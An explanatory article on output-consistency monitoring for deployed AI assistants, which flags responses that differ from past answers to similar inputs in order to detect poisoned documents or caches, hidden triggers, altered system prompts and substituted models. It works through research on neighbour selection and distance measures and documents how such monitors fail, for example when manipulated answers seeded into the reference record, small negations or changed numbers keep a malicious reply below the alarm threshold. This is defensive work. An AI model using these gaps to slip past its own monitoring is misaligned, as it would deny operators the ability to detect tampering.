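# Output-consistency testing: flagging AI responses that differ from past responses to similar inputs

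## What the test compares and why it can work

Output-consistency testing compares each new response from an AI system with its past responses to similar inputs, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The test is meant to catch tampering, such as an attacker planting false text in the documents that the system reads or changing its instructions. A change in the answers may be the only sign of tampering that the operator has.

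Suppose a shop's support assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text. Hundreds of customers have asked it when their refund will arrive, and it has told them all, in varying words, that refunds take five days. Today a customer asks the same question, and the assistant tells her to send her card details to a new address. A filter for abusive language would not stop this message, because it is fluent and polite, but it clearly differs from the earlier answers.

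### The parts of the test

The customer's question is the *input*. The monitor compares the new output with those in the *reference record*, a store of past inputs and outputs. Few past inputs will match the new one word for word, so the monitor looks for *neighbours*, past inputs similar enough to the new one for their outputs to be comparable. "When do I get my money back?" is a neighbour here, and "How do I change my delivery address?" is not. The monitor then measures how much the new output differs from each neighbour's output, a number called the *output distance*. It combines these distances into an *anomaly score*, often scaled by how much the neighbours' outputs differ from one another. A score above the *threshold* raises an *alarm*, and someone then has to decide how to respond.

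All of this needs a way to turn text into something measurable. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026), for example, uses 384 numbers per query. To compare two embeddings, most systems use *cosine similarity*, which *ContextCache* (2025) describes as the closeness of two vectors in angle:

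cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the toy embeddings a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. One minus the similarity, here 0.2, can serve as the output distance.

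In the refund case, using invented numbers, if the past answers lie 0.05 apart on average and the new one lies 0.40 away from them, the scaled score is 8. With a threshold of 3, the test flags it. Scaling matters because answers to some requests normally vary more. Past answers to "write a birthday poem for my colleague" might lie 0.40 apart on average, so another poem at that distance scores 1 and isn't flagged.

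### Common overall, wrong for its input

A *conditional anomaly* is an output that is unusual for its input, though it may be common overall. For example, "Please enter your card details" may occur thousands of times in the shop's record as the answer to customers who want to pay, but it is odd as an answer to someone who wants a refund. A monitor that looked only for rare outputs would miss it. Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, illustrates the idea with a drug whose dose rises with age. A young patient gets a dose that many other patients also get, but it is higher than the dose for patients his age.

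*Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data* (Hong and Hauskrecht, 2016) defines a conditional outlier as a case whose responses differ so much from those in similar contexts that one suspects "a different response mechanism" behind them. This definition suits tampering well because a substituted model is a different response mechanism.

Their example is a collection of tagged photographs. A detector that scores each picture and its tags as a single unit flags correct tags on pictures of rare subjects, because the subjects are rare, and passes wrong tags on pictures of common subjects. This joint approach flags a low joint probability P(y, x) of output y and input x, while the conditional approach flags a low P(y | x) = P(y, x) / P(x). Suppose one question in a thousand concerns customs forms, and the assistant gives the standard answer to those 90% of the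 time. The joint probability is 0.0009. Suppose also that one question in ten concerns refunds, and a particular odd answer to those turns up 1% of the time. The joint probability is 0.001, so the joint measure ranks the correct customs answer as more suspicious than the odd refund answer. Dividing by P(x) gives 0.9 for the customs answer and 0.01 for the refund answer, which correctly ranks the refund answer as more suspicious.

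The idea comes from medicine. Valko traces it to a 2007 paper he co-wrote with Hauskrecht and others, *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, though he also describes a similar method that Song and colleagues published the same year. Hauskrecht's group took the records of 2,287 pneumonia patients and looked at one decision, whether doctors had treated the patient in hospital or at home. The method used comparable past patients to estimate how probable each decision was, and flagged the decision if the probability fell below a threshold. Three physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and judged 23 of the decisions anomalous. At one setting, the method found 53% of those, and half of its alarms were correct. These figures are inflated, since the researchers had picked 21 of the 100 cases because a simple detector had flagged them. After correcting for this, they estimated that about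 one in three alarms was correct and that the method found 30% of the anomalies.

Past records give a usable probability estimate for each option in a choice between home and hospital, but there are too many possible paragraphs of prose to estimate probabilities by counting how often each has occurred. The framework does not depend on probability alone, however. *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2008) replaces it with a more general measure of how far a decision y departs from the usual pattern for a context x. The paper proposes calibrating the threshold to, for instance, an acceptable *false alarm rate*, the share of legitimate outputs that the test flags. For text, the distance between embeddings can serve as this measure of departure.

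### Two assumptions

The test works only if similar inputs normally get similar outputs and manipulation changes an output more than normal variation does, and neither condition is guaranteed.

Some of the most direct evidence on similar inputs comes from *semantic caches*, which answer a new query with the saved response to a similar earlier one so that the operator doesn't have to run the model again. As Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, the cache stores each query's text, embedding and answer. If the cosine similarity between a new query and a stored one reaches a cutoff, the user gets the stored answer; otherwise the model writes a new answer, which the cache also saves. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer semantic caching on their cloud platforms. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* sets the cutoff at 0.90, so "weather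 India" and "India weather forecast", with a similarity of about 0.94, share one answer.

A cache therefore relies on the same regularity as the test, so its mistakes are relevant to both. *MemBoost* (2026) calls the serious mistake a false hit, in which the user gets the answer to a different question that only looked similar. *TweakLLM* (2025) measured false hits on pairs of questions from the website Quora. At a similarity cutoff of 0.70, about 10% of hits returned an answer that did not fit. One much stricter configuration reduced that to 3% but found only about a fifth of the matches it should have found. False hits occur because nearly identical queries can differ in a constraint or a requested fact that changes the right answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out. *KGCache* (2026) therefore treats embedding similarity as a signal for retrieval, not as proof that two queries have the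 same intent.

The test can tolerate more mismatched neighbours than a cache can. A cache returns a single neighbour's answer, whereas the test can average over many, so one poor match in ten has a limited effect. Mismatches distort the average more if they are systematic, which is one reason why Valko and Hauskrecht (2008), in *Distance Metric Learning for Conditional Anomaly Detection*, stress that such methods depend heavily on the metric that selects the comparable cases.

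An unchanged system can give different outputs for inputs with the same meaning. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 positions without pawns and on rotated and mirrored versions of them, which doesn't change who is winning. The engine rates a position on a scale from −1 to 1. Its ratings of the original and transformed versions differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. The engine ran deterministically, so these differences were not due to chance. Large inconsistencies were much rarer than small ones, which leaves room to set a threshold between them.

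Whether a manipulated response crosses that line depends on what the attacker wants. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, a defence for semantic caches, assume that a malicious response tends to lie far from the genuine one, because an attacker typically wants the victim to do something different, such as installing malware or accepting a refusal in place of an answer. They call this "semantic separability". The assumption is plausible for the message about card details, but much less so for an attacker who changes "five days" to "fifty days", or two digits in an account number. Zhang and colleagues object to LaCache on the grounds that a wrong answer in similar wording can pass. Their example of an invalid answer is a cache entry that names the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps, which differs from a correct entry by little more than a name.

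The test also requires that most of the recorded answers are sound. *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach* (2010) states the equivalent premise for medicine, that past patient records reflect the local standard of care. If an AI assistant has been giving out the wrong address since its first day, the test would flag the correct one.

### What might have been tampered with

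Five kinds of manipulation are in view:

- Poisoned retrieved text: an attacker plants false or malicious text in the documents that the system looks up before answering.
- Poisoned cache: an attacker gets a bad answer stored under a query that resembles the ones other people will ask.
- Hidden trigger: the model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a particular pattern.
- Altered system prompt: someone changes the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.
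- Substituted model: a different model, or a modified copy, answers in place of the approved one.

Some of these can be detected more directly. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of an AI security guide from a software-security non-profit, recommends recording a checksum of the approved model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and comparing it before each deployment. It also recommends checking system prompts against approved versions while the system runs. Where an operator can run these checks, they give better evidence than any comparison of answers. But a company that rents a model over the internet can't check its weights, and a checksum doesn't help when an intact model reads a false document.

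### What to compare the output with

The standard form of the test compares a response with the system's own past outputs, so it needs neighbours, meaning similar past inputs. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) cites a figure of about 31% for the share of user queries that resemble earlier ones. A support desk presumably sees more repetition than that, and a general chatbot may see less, but both will get some inputs with no usable neighbours. Valko calls such cases isolated points. Past outputs don't support any alternative response to them, so the test should return no verdict, because a high score would reflect the novelty of the question.

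A monitor can instead run the same input through the same model again and compare the original output with these *resamples*. LaCache does a version of this. When a query matches a cache entry, a model generates the start of a new answer, by default 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the user gets the stored answer only if its opening resembles the new one. This can help detect a poisoned cache because the new answer doesn't come from the cache. Resampling doesn't help with an altered system prompt, because the resamples come from the altered system too and agree with the suspicious output. A hidden trigger causes the same problem if it is still in the input.

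The remaining choice of reference is a response from another model. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) uses a judge model to decide whether each passage of a response complies with a reference text. Its aim is to find invented facts, but the same comparison can be used here. An independent model is unlikely to share the trigger, and it does not receive the altered prompt. However, it lacks this shop's refund policy unless someone supplies it, and its different style increases the ordinary distance between honest answers. The choices of reference can overlap in practice. For example, Liang and colleagues let a small draft model write the fresh opening to save money.

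None of these references shows which of two differing responses is the bad one. *Fake or Real* (2025) describes a competition in which participants receive two summaries of the same astronomy magazine article, one from a properly working language model and one from a maliciously altered model, and have to tell which is which. Knowing that the summaries differ doesn't help them choose. Fluri and colleagues make the same point about strict logical checks, where a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which.

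An alarm from a consistency test proves less than a contradiction does, because the inputs are only similar and both answers may be right. It shows that a response differs from past ones, but not that it is wrong or malicious. In 2007, Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledged it was a conjecture that unusual decisions are worth an alert. *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (2010) later tested the conjecture with a panel of 15 critical-care experts and found some support for it. In the shop example, the assistant's answer would get the same high score if the shop had changed its refund period to ten days last night and this were the first answer to reflect the change.

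## Choosing the past inputs that count as similar

The test's result depends on which past cases the monitor retrieves. If the shop's monitor compares answers about refunds with answers about deliveries, it will flag honest ones. If an attacker caused some of the recorded refund answers, the monitor may pass the next malicious one.

### What to store with each case

A question and its answer are not enough. A customer who writes "yes, go ahead" may be agreeing to a refund or to a cancelled order, and only the earlier messages show which. Data that the user never sees can matter too. Chillara, Kline and colleagues (2026), in *SemanticALLI*, describe a marketing assistant that builds charts on request, and they store each request together with a description of the data available to the assistant. A reference record needs at least these items besides the question and answer:

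| Item | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Full context, including earlier messages | Short follow-ups look alike whatever they refer to |
| Version of the system prompt | Answers written under old instructions make a correct new answer look odd |
| Version of the model | A new style after an approved update looks like tampering |
| Retrieved documents | An investigator can't tell a poisoned source from a changed model |
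| Time | Nobody can find and remove the answers from a known attack, or retire outdated ones |

The version fields should name the version that the operator approved. If the monitor instead looked up past cases by a fingerprint of the running system prompt, an altered prompt would have no past cases, and the test would have nothing to compare its responses with.

### When the record already contains manipulated answers

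Suppose the monitor retrieves ten past refund answers. As in the earlier example, honest answers are 0.05 apart and the message asking for card details is 0.40 away from them, so it scores 8 against a threshold of 3. If one of the ten is instead an earlier variant of the malicious message, 0.05 from the new one, the new message's average distance to the ten falls to 0.365, the average distance among the ten rises to 0.12, and the score drops to about 3.0. With two such variants, the score is 1.9 and the message passes. Using medians instead of averages keeps the score at 8 with up to three variants, but with four it drops to 1.

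An attacker may be able to put such answers in the record without having access to it. In the attacks on semantic caches that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker only sends requests through the normal interface. Each request rewords a question that other people will ask and adds text that makes the model give a malicious answer. The cache saves the answer under the whole request, which is still similar enough to the plain question to match it. Without a defence, between 30.0% and 91.6% of these entries later served a malicious answer, depending on the type of attack. A reference record that logs all traffic has the same weakness.

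Their defence could also screen a reference record. It deletes parts of the stored request and checks whether the rest becomes more similar to the incoming question. Deleting the attacker's addition makes the request more similar, while deleting part of a genuine paraphrase usually makes it less similar. Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" would also trigger this check, so the defence also tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. With settings that reject about 5% of valid matches, it blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of the poisoned entries. It would not catch answers corrupted by a poisoned document or an altered system prompt, because the stored requests in those cases contain no attacker's addition.

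A more general precaution is to keep new answers out of the record until someone has checked them. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache design that could serve as a model. It has a read-only store of answers to frequent questions, which the operator vets in advance, and a separate store that collects live answers. The paper also suggests marking which live entries came from the vetted store and when. A monitor built this way would compare new outputs only with vetted ones. It would cover fewer questions, since vetting takes work and answers to rare questions are unlikely to be vetted.

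### How many neighbours to take

To find neighbours, the monitor embeds the new input and searches the record for the closest stored embeddings. It should filter by task and approved version before the search, because if it took the 40 closest cases first and then discarded those from other versions, it might have only three left. The search can return a fixed number of cases (the *k* nearest) or all cases within a fixed distance (the *radius*). The *k* nearest may include cases that are not close at all, while a radius may return thousands of cases or none.

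A small k gives a noisy comparison. If the distances from a new output to its neighbours' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the neighbours are independent, the average distance has a standard error of 0.05 with 4 neighbours and 0.02 with 25. But a larger k includes less similar inputs. If only 25 past questions are about refunds, setting k to 100 adds 75 about exchanges and cancelled orders. These bias the average, and adding more questions like them can't remove the bias.

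Hauskrecht and colleagues found few if any past pneumonia patients who matched a new one exactly, so there was too little data to compare only identical cases. Comparing each patient with everyone else caused false alarms, because a treatment that is routine for a small group of patients looks unusual in the full data. They therefore looked for a group that was both similar enough and large enough, and settled on the 40 best matches.

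Training on only the 40 best matches helped a simple model but not a more complex one. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between correct alarms and missed anomalies over all thresholds (1 is perfect). The simple model, which treated the symptoms as independent of one another given the decision, scored 0.42 when trained on all patients and 0.60 when trained on the 40 best matches. The complex model, which allowed for links between symptoms, scored 0.56 in both cases, and only 0.52 when they chose the 40 with a cruder distance. They suggest that 40 patients are too few to estimate the complex model's many parameters. A consistency test for text that averages output distances has almost no parameters to estimate, so it probably resembles the simple model and works better with a small set of close matches.

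There is nothing special about the number 40. In 2008, Valko and colleagues listed the fixed number as a limitation of their own method, since the right number depends on the patient and the available data. A sensible compromise is to take up to k neighbours within a radius and require a minimum number.

### Learning which differences matter

All of this assumes a good measure of closeness between inputs. Hauskrecht and colleagues used the general form

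r²(x, x′) = (x − x′) Γ⁻¹ (x − x′)ᵀ

where x and x′ are lists of attributes for two patients and the matrix Γ⁻¹ determines how much each attribute counts. If Γ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary (squared) Euclidean distance. If Γ is the covariance matrix of the attributes, it is the Mahalanobis distance, which avoids counting the same information twice when two attributes usually go together. Neither takes account of the decision under review. The researchers therefore gave each attribute a weight according to how well it predicted hospital admission, and this weighted distance produced the 0.60.

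Valko and colleagues also had an algorithm learn the weights. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) adjusts them so that a case's nearest neighbours predict its decision as accurately as possible. The score they used amounts to the average detection rate over false alarm rates of 5% or less, and random guessing would get 2.5%. When closer patients counted for more, the learned distance scored 20.2% with the 40 nearest patients, against 15.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 8.0% for Euclidean distance. When the distance was used only to pick the 40 patients, who then all counted equally, the choice of distance made little difference, and all versions scored between 16.4% and 17.6%. The test set had only 23 anomalies, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between 8.0% and 20.2% is large enough to suggest that a monitor that weights neighbours by closeness needs a suitable distance.

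Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026) take a similar approach for text in *MVR-cache*. In their example, the task is to say whether a review of a crime drama is friendly. The nearest neighbour of a positive review is a negative review of a similar drama, because both are mostly about crime. Their system splits each prompt into segments, embeds each one separately and matches them one by one. They train the splitting so that prompts with the same answer are closest. They report up to 37% more cache hits in their abstract and up to 25% in their introduction. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) found a smaller gain on web searches with an error limit of 1%. The system answered 3.17% of queries from the cache, compared with 3.01% for whole-prompt matching.

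### Damping alarms on isolated cases

Even with a good distance measure, some inputs have no close neighbours, and their few distant neighbours may all have had a different output by chance. *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions* (Valko, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to lower the anomaly score of such inputs. Its *soft harmonic method* links patients in a network, with stronger links between more similar patients. Each patient has a label for the doctor's decision, such as +1 if the doctor gave a drug and −1 if not. The labels spread along the links until every patient has an inferred label between −1 and +1. The anomaly score is the difference between a patient's inferred and actual labels.

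To damp alarms, the researchers connect every patient to one extra node, the *sink*, whose label is always 0. A simplified version, which leaves out the patient's own label, shows the effect:

inferred label = Σ wⱼℓⱼ / (Σ wⱼ + γ)

Here wⱼ is the strength of the link to neighbour j, ℓⱼ is that neighbour's label, and γ is the strength of the link to the sink. Suppose a patient's label is −1, all the neighbours' labels are +1, and γ is 1. If the links to the neighbours add up to 10, the inferred label is 10/11, or 0.91, and the anomaly score is 1.91 out of a possible 2. If they add up to only 0.1, the inferred label is 0.09 and the score is 1.09. Without the sink, the patient would score 2 in both cases.

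The method also assumes that some past labels may be wrong, so the network can override them. This matters for tampering because a simple nearest-neighbour comparison tends to miss clustered anomalies. On three artificial datasets, where it was known how anomalous each case was, the method correctly identified the more anomalous of two cases 63% to 82% of the time, compared with about 61% to 67% for a nearest-neighbour comparison with similarity weights. It also did better on 222 decisions that clinical experts had rated. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the sink contributed.

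Free-text responses aren't labeled +1 or −1, but a monitor could still apply the damping by multiplying the anomaly score by Σ wⱼ / (Σ wⱼ + γ). This factor is 0.91 for the well-connected patient above and 0.09 for the isolated one.

### Similar questions with different answers

A close neighbour can also be the wrong one to compare with. Chillara and colleagues give the example of "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel". The two requests have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but DDA and GA4 are different ways of crediting sales to advertisements, so the correct figures differ. A monitor that treated the requests as neighbours would measure a large output distance between two correct reports.

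Zhang and colleagues call a match valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the facts, constraints and instructions in the new query. They replayed three sets of real prompts and counted a match whenever the cosine similarity reached 0.90. Only 15.8% of the matches were valid for chat prompts, 14.2% for web searches and 53.3% for classification tasks. Averaging over neighbours can't make up for poor matches when they are eight in ten of the total, as they were for chat and search. These figures rely on the benchmark's own labels for which prompts are equivalent, and Singh and colleagues found occasional inconsistencies in those labels. The results are also much worse than TweakLLM's on Quora questions, which used a lower cutoff, so a cutoff that works on one kind of traffic can fail badly on another.

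Raising the cutoff helps only if correct matches have higher similarities than incorrect ones. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined 45,000 classification prompts and found that the similarities of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily. If an incorrect match has a similarity of 0.96 and a correct one has 0.93, every cutoff that accepts the correct match also accepts the incorrect one.

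Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than the choice of cutoff. An embedding squeezes a text of any length into a fixed list of numbers, and in doing so it may lose the detail that decides whether an old answer still fits. They express this with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let Y be whether the match is valid, X the full text of both queries and the stored answer, and Z the embeddings of the two queries. Then

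I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

The last term is the information about validity that the text contains but the embeddings don't. If it is above zero, no matching rule that uses only the embeddings can recover that information.

The equation doesn't show how large the loss is, so the researchers also measured it. They trained classifiers to recognise invalid matches and tested them on a type of poisoning absent from the training data. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a classifier that used the two query embeddings caught 61.5% of the poisoned matches, while one that used their measures of what happens after deleting parts of the text caught 96.7%. They designed those measures for poisoned requests, so the advantage may be smaller for honest pairs like the two revenue reports.

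The monitor should therefore keep the original text in each reference record and check it after the embedding search. Chillara and colleagues can require a match to share certain terms. This takes little computation and rejects the GA4 request as a neighbour of the DDA one, but it only works where someone can list the terms that matter. A language model can make a broader check. Singh and colleagues had one compare names, places, times and quantities in 100 borderline pairs, and it agreed with human reviewers on 99 of them. Such checks are slow, though. A similar judge took 4.4 seconds per match in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which is acceptable for a monitor that reviews answers after delivery but awkward for one that holds them back.

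### A separate cutoff for each stored prompt

Schroeder and colleagues' own remedy is to learn how similarity relates to validity for each stored prompt. Their cache, vCache, estimates the probability that a stored answer matches the one the model would give now:

Pr(match given s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t)))

Here s is the similarity between the new prompt and the stored one, t is the similarity at which a match is 50% likely, and γ (a different quantity from the sink's γ) sets how steeply the curve rises. If γ is 50, a similarity of 0.96 gives a 95% chance of a match for a stored prompt with t = 0.90, but only 38% for one with t = 0.97. Each time the cache gets a new answer from the model, it records the similarity and whether the new answer agreed with the stored one, then refits t and γ.

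The operator sets an error limit δ, say 1%. If the cache asks the model with probability e and otherwise reuses an answer that is right with probability p, the user gets the right answer with probability e + (1 − e)p, where "right" means what the model would have said. Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives

e ≥ (1 − δ − p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.953 and δ = 0.01, the cache must call the model about 79% of the time. It uses a pessimistic estimate of p because a curve based on a few observations may be wrong.

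In practice this is very cautious. Cui and colleagues found that vCache's actual error rate was only 12% to 55% of its limit on three sets of queries. One reason is that vCache never reuses an answer until it has four observations for that stored prompt, and 33% to 64% of its decisions concerned prompts with fewer. Even so, it exceeded the limit in one of 15 combinations of data and limit. Cui and colleagues' alternative, which shares observations among paraphrases of the same question, stayed within the limit in all 15 and reused 40% more answers on the three sets.

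A consistency test could use such curves to choose neighbours, for instance by accepting only stored prompts with at least a 95% chance of a match. It should share observations in the same way, or it would discard many usable neighbours. It would also have more observations to learn from than a cache has, because the model answers every query. But those answers are the ones the test is meant to check. If a manipulated answer disagrees with a stored one, the disagreement would count as evidence that the two questions differ, and after a few such cases the monitor would stop using the neighbours that could expose the attack. Only answers that have passed some other check should therefore update the curves.

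The error limit also covers only whether reused answers agree with the model's, not whether they are correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports that 62% to 92% of the answers reused by a vCache-style cache were wrong, because the model that wrote them was right only 8% to 38% of the time. Errors in past responses carry over to a consistency test in the same way.

### When no neighbour is close enough

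In the web searches that Cui and colleagues studied, 30% of the queries had no equivalent in the data. Damping gives such cases a low score, which makes them look the same as ordinary answers. It is better for the monitor to abstain and record that it did so.

Hauskrecht and colleagues' rule for rejecting a comparison adapts easily to text. They computed the average distance from the new patient to the best matches, then did the same for each of those matches. If the new patient's average differed from the others' by more than two standard deviations, they rejected the comparison. For example, if the neighbours of a new question lie on average 0.10 from their own nearest cases, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the monitor would abstain when the new question's average distance exceeded 0.14. The rule can fail in sparse regions, where the neighbours' own distances are also large, so a fixed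 radius and a minimum number of neighbours are useful as well.

When the test abstains, the output should go to another check, such as a comparison with resampled answers or with a different model's answer. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the test by making the malicious answer depend on an unusual input, as many hidden triggers do.

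## Measuring how far a new output lies from earlier ones

Once the monitor has found the neighbours, it needs an output distance that is small between honest answers worded differently and large between an honest answer and a manipulated one. This is hard because two honest answers may differ in most of their words, while a manipulation may change only one. Every common measure misses some changes of this kind, and which ones it misses depends on the measure.

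### Word overlap

The simplest measure counts shared words. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. "Refunds take five days" and "Refunds take fifty days" share three words out of five, so their similarity is 0.60. "You will get your money back within five days" shares only two words out of 11 with the first sentence, a similarity of 0.18, although it keeps the first sentence's meaning and the fifty-day version does not. The measure also ignores word order, so it treats "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" as identical.

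The problem is general because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 between instructions and their natural reversals, and about 0.06 between instructions and faithful rewrites.

Word counts are more useful for finding content that no earlier answer contained. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a system for detecting invented facts, pools a response with other responses to the same question and estimates the probability of each word as

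p(word) = (count + 1) / (N + V)

where N is the total number of words and V the number of distinct ones. Suppose N is 220 and V is 60. A word that occurs 11 times gets a probability of 0.043, and one that occurs only in the new answer gets 0.007. An unfamiliar web address would therefore stand out, but so would a harmless synonym. To reduce this problem, the system adds together the probabilities of words with nearly the same embedding.

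### Embedding distance

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each and pools these into a single vector, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes. The cosine distance between two such vectors (one minus their cosine similarity) handles paraphrase much better than word overlap does, but it is weak on negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to the models learning from the words that surround each word. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have opposite meanings but almost the same words.

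In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters considered almost equivalent. One widely used model gave this pair a similarity of 0.88, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.96. Of the nine models in the example, eight placed the negation closer and one had a tie. Across many sentence pairs that people had rated as roughly similar, the original sentence was closer to its negation than to the similar sentence 52% of the time.

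Embedding models detect swapped roles a little more reliably than negations or antonyms. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compared each sentence with a true paraphrase and with an altered version that meant something else. Across 29 embedding models, the altered version was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was in 21% of cases when the alteration swapped who did what to whom, 29% when it negated something and 31% when it substituted an antonym.

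*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on numbers, using questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than the monitor's, because the model has to represent which number satisfies the condition, while the monitor only has to detect that a number has changed. The result therefore suggests a weakness but doesn't measure it directly.

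Names can cause the opposite problem, a distance that is too large. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, changed only the names of people and countries in summaries of films and books. The average similarity between versions of the same summary ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model. In a separate example, 13 of 14 models placed a story about Alejandro feeding an injured bird closer to one about Alejandro eating it than to one about Jelani feeding it. A monitor could therefore flag a correct refund answer because the customer's name differs from those in earlier answers.

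Manchanda and Shivaswamy's remedy is to delete names before embedding the text. A monitor for tampering should delete only names that are irrelevant to the answer, such as the customer's. If it also deleted the names of recommended suppliers, it couldn't detect that an attacker had replaced one. Keeping supplier names in the embedding isn't enough, because *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) notes that embeddings of similar names, such as John Adams and John Hamm, are difficult to tell apart.

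The closest test of a deployed monitor is Frias's audit of a "drift guard". The guard compared an instruction with a rewritten version and raised an alarm if the cosine distance between them exceeded 0.4. Frias tried 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the guard flagged none of them. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which produced a distance of only 0.04. The guard did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must". A lower threshold would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites covered nearly the same range of distances as those that changed the meaning.

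The audit was small, and the guard used only one embedding model. Some other models could often distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. This suggests that a monitor would work better on an assistant that uses stock phrases than on one that words each answer differently. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' best model scored 0.95 out of 1 when the true paraphrases stayed close to the original wording, and 0.80 when they varied more.

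### BERTScore

*BERTScore* keeps a separate embedding for each token instead of pooling them. It matches every token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the embedding of token i in the earlier answer, which has m tokens, and h′ⱼ is the embedding of token j in the new one. R is the *recall*. The same calculation starting from the new answer's tokens gives the *precision*, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. Keeping them separate is useful for detecting tampering, because a deleted warning mainly lowers the recall and an added instruction mainly lowers the precision.

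Similarity scores can also miss large differences between numbers. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that two sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20% had a similarity score of 0.97. They also found that 4% and 40% scored as more similar (0.976) than 3.56% and 4% (0.964). They explain that the software splits "3.56" into several tokens, none of which represents its size, while "4" closely matches "40".

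BERTScore ranked the smallest change to a number as closer to the original than the largest change with 83% to 92% accuracy when both changes were made to the same sentence. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 68% when the changes were in different sentences. This drop matters for a monitor because its threshold has to work across many sentences.

### Two-way entailment

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and classifies their relation as entailment, contradiction or neither. If each text entails the other, they count as having the same meaning. "Refunds take five days" and "Refunds take fifty days" are worded similarly, but neither entails the other, so they count as having different meanings.

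Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, popularised comparing sampled answers by meaning instead of wording. A consistency test can use entailment to measure the share of neighbours whose answers don't match the new one. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison across models. They group each model's answers by two-way entailment, take one answer from the largest group as that model's main answer, and check how many other models' main answers disagree with it.

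The method can fail when two correct answers differ in length. "Charles Darwin" and "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" both correctly answer the same question, but the first doesn't entail the date in the second. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) tested 1,000 such pairs of short and long correct answers, and an NLI model gave them an average entailment probability of 0.29.

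However, a monitor shouldn't ignore extra detail, because an attacker may leave the correct answer intact and add something. For example, "Refunds take five days. Send your card details to this address" entails the usual answer but isn't entailed by it. The monitor should therefore record entailment in each direction separately. If the new answer entails the old ones but they don't entail it, the new answer has added something, and another check is needed to determine whether the addition is harmless.

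The quality of the NLI model is also a problem. On Frias's instructions, one NLI model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of texts but 0.53 on a second, separately written set. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered text scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance.) Results are better on other material. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with human ones and found pairwise agreement of 0.85 to 0.89 for an NLI model, 0.80 to 0.84 for an LLM and 0.79 to 0.82 for embeddings. The NLI model's lead over embeddings was modest there, so an operator should test both on its own answers before choosing the slower one.

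### A model as judge

A monitor can also show an LLM the question and both answers and ask whether the answers differ in any way that matters. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) uses such a judge partly because it may handle negation better than embeddings. The instructions can specify which differences matter, for example by telling the judge to ignore greetings and extra detail but report any change in what the customer should do.

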